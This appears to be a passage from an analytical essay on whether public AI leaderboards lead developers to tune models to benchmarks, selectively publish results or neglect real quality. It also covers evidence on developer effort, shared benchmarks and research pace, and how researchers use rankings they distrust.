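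There is some evidence that developers don't tune very heavily to the tests they advertise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' abilities twice, once from benchmarks on which leading labs had published results and once from other benchmarks. If developers mainly tuned to the first group, their models should score higher on the first estimate. The difference was not statistically significant, which makes a very large effect less likely, but a moderate one could have gone undetected. The comparison may also hide some tuning, because a benchmark counted as advertised if a single leading lab had reported a score on it once, and because tuning to one coding test may raise scores on others.

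AI developers have more power than students or fitness-app users to choose which results are published. A developer can test 27 variants and release one, whereas a student can't withhold a poor exam mark and a fitness tracker records bad days as well as good ones. According to Branford and Kraft, Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

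Developers can choose which scores to publish, which weakens any comparison with experiments in which researchers saw everything the participants did. If a leaderboard raises the average step count, people probably walked more, but a rise in developers' published scores may only mean that they had more results to choose from. Entering extra models can also change the ranking. In a test on a preference-based ranking, *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) added ten copies of whichever model helped a chosen competitor most. This typically moved the competitor up one to seven places, and in one case from 19th to 4th.

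Developers may behave better than some of the people in the studies because their users can notice poor quality. The paid annotators lost nothing when their counts became less accurate. A company can lose customers if its model is worse than they expected from its rank, so *a* is larger for developers. In the small model, with γ = 3 and b = 1, raising *a* from 1 to 5 eliminates tuning and increases real work from 0.67 to 6.

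Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a fast-food franchisee keeps at least 90% of sales revenue and also benefits if the restaurant becomes more valuable, so a strong reward for sales is less likely to make them neglect the restaurant. Managers of company-owned restaurants have no such stake and typically receive no reward for sales or profits. An AI developer is more like a franchisee, because it owns its reputation. Evidence of point farming on Duolingo and careless work by paid annotators may therefore exaggerate the risk that leaderboards lead AI developers to neglect quality.

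But this protection depends on whether users notice errors. A programmer soon notices if a program crashes, while someone who reads a confident but false answer about history may never find out. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to make real improvements in coding than in answers that few people check.

### Whether leaderboards raise developers' effort

Leaderboards may not make AI developers work harder at all. Every major developer competes on them, so there is no comparison group. Comparing the years before and after a leaderboard appeared wouldn't help much, because spending on AI and computing power grew rapidly over the same period.

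Students and walkers also had plenty of spare time they could give to the activity. AI companies already compete for customers and pay people to work on their models full-time, so a leaderboard may mainly change what those people work on.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) provides some evidence on this, using Arena's ratings to study how 12 developers' models improved in categories such as coding, maths and creative writing. For every additional ten points a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next release improved by an extra 4.8 points there.

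Developers may have used the leaderboard to find their weaknesses, but customers would complain about the same weaknesses, and it is often easier to improve at something you do badly. Regression to the mean could also produce this pattern, although the researchers' checks suggest that noise in the ratings doesn't explain all of it. They say their results don't show that the leaderboard caused the improvement.

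A benchmark maker could run an experiment by writing twenty sets of tasks, publishing rankings for ten chosen at random and secretly testing models on all twenty. If models improved more on the ranked sets, even on new questions, the rankings would have influenced what developers worked on. The experiment wouldn't show whether developers had done more work in total.

### Shared benchmarks and the pace of research

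Leaderboards could speed up research even if nobody works any harder. The statistician David Donoho makes this argument about what he calls common tasks, in which researchers all get the same data and the same problem, and a referee scores their methods on hidden test data. Researchers can then quickly see which methods work and build on the best ones, without arguing about whether each team chose a test that suited it.

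Chen and colleagues, citing Donoho, describe benchmarks as the key driver of progress in machine learning. Their main example is ImageNet, a contest to identify what is in photographs. It helped persuade researchers to adopt deep learning, the approach behind today's AI models.

*Challenges in Representation Learning* (2013), a report on three machine-learning contests, gives another reason why contests can help. Researchers are expected to publish new ideas, so the best researchers spend their time refining methods they invented. In a contest, they use whatever they think will win. The report says this drew attention to several effective methods that researchers had neglected, but warns that a contest is not a controlled experiment.

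The argument is weaker for current AI leaderboards. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks used to come with a fixed set of training data, while those for language models usually provide only the test. A developer can therefore get a higher score by using better data, using more computing power or training on material closer to the test, and outsiders can't tell which. If the company also keeps its methods secret, other researchers know that something worked but don't know what to copy.

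Critics reply that benchmarks also narrow research. Branford and Kraft argue that benchmarks determine which kinds of system people build, which may keep the field from pursuing more useful ones. They cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which had a disputed definition of what they measured or no definition. Slightly under half came with no reported evidence or argument that they measured what they were supposed to. Faster progress on a "reasoning" benchmark has little value if the benchmark measures something else.

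Sadeghi and colleagues mention a similar concern from earlier research, that frequent benchmarking favours small improvements over risky, long-term projects. For example, a researcher whose idea takes five years to beat the best score will have few results to show during the first four years.

Raman and colleagues' data offer a partial test of whether developers were all aiming at the same target in the same way. If they were, their models' relative strengths should have become more alike, but the researchers found little sign that this happened between March 2024 and September 2026. For example, Cohere's models remained relatively good at creative writing, while Anthropic's remained relatively weak in the English category. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed above or below what the researchers' model predicted in every quarter.

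These differences are smaller in more recent data. The gap in overall ratings between first and tenth place also shrank, by 53% from July 2024 to September 2026. People also use a wider range of models. OpenRouter is a service that gives access to many companies' models. The effective number of developers used there, which counts those with more traffic more heavily, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

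So competition hasn't made the leading chatbots interchangeable. But this is only weak evidence against Branford and Kraft, who also worry about research that nobody does. If a lab abandons a promising project because it wouldn't raise any score, that project will never appear in Arena's ratings.

### How researchers use rankings they distrust

Developers have less reason to tune their models for a leaderboard if readers ignore its rankings. Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer science researchers, all graduate students or postdocs, about how they choose AI models. They found that the interviewees deeply distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide.

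The interviews also suggest that leaderboards had limited influence. Seven of the eight interviewees relied mainly on recommendations from other people, and one estimated that these accounted for 90% of their use. Five had known little or nothing about AI leaderboards beforehand. However, leaderboards could still influence people who have never opened one, because colleagues may pass on what they have read there.

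Researchers in natural language processing, who study how computers handle human language, felt they had to compare their work with the best-scoring systems on the leaderboards. Those who studied computer systems, privacy or how people use computers reported no such pressure. Participants in every field preferred leaderboards based on votes to those based on fixed tests, and seven of the eight wanted to see what each model costs.

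Eight people recruited through one university department and personal contacts can't represent all researchers. They also weren't choosing models for large companies, whose decisions probably matter more to AI developers.

Distrust of scores can encourage tuning. If readers can't tell which developers have tuned their models, they may discount every score equally. Suppose they subtract five points from each. A developer that scored 80 without tuning is then judged to have earned 75, while a rival with an equally good model that reached 85 by tuning is judged to have earned 80. The first developer then has a reason to tune so that its model is judged correctly.
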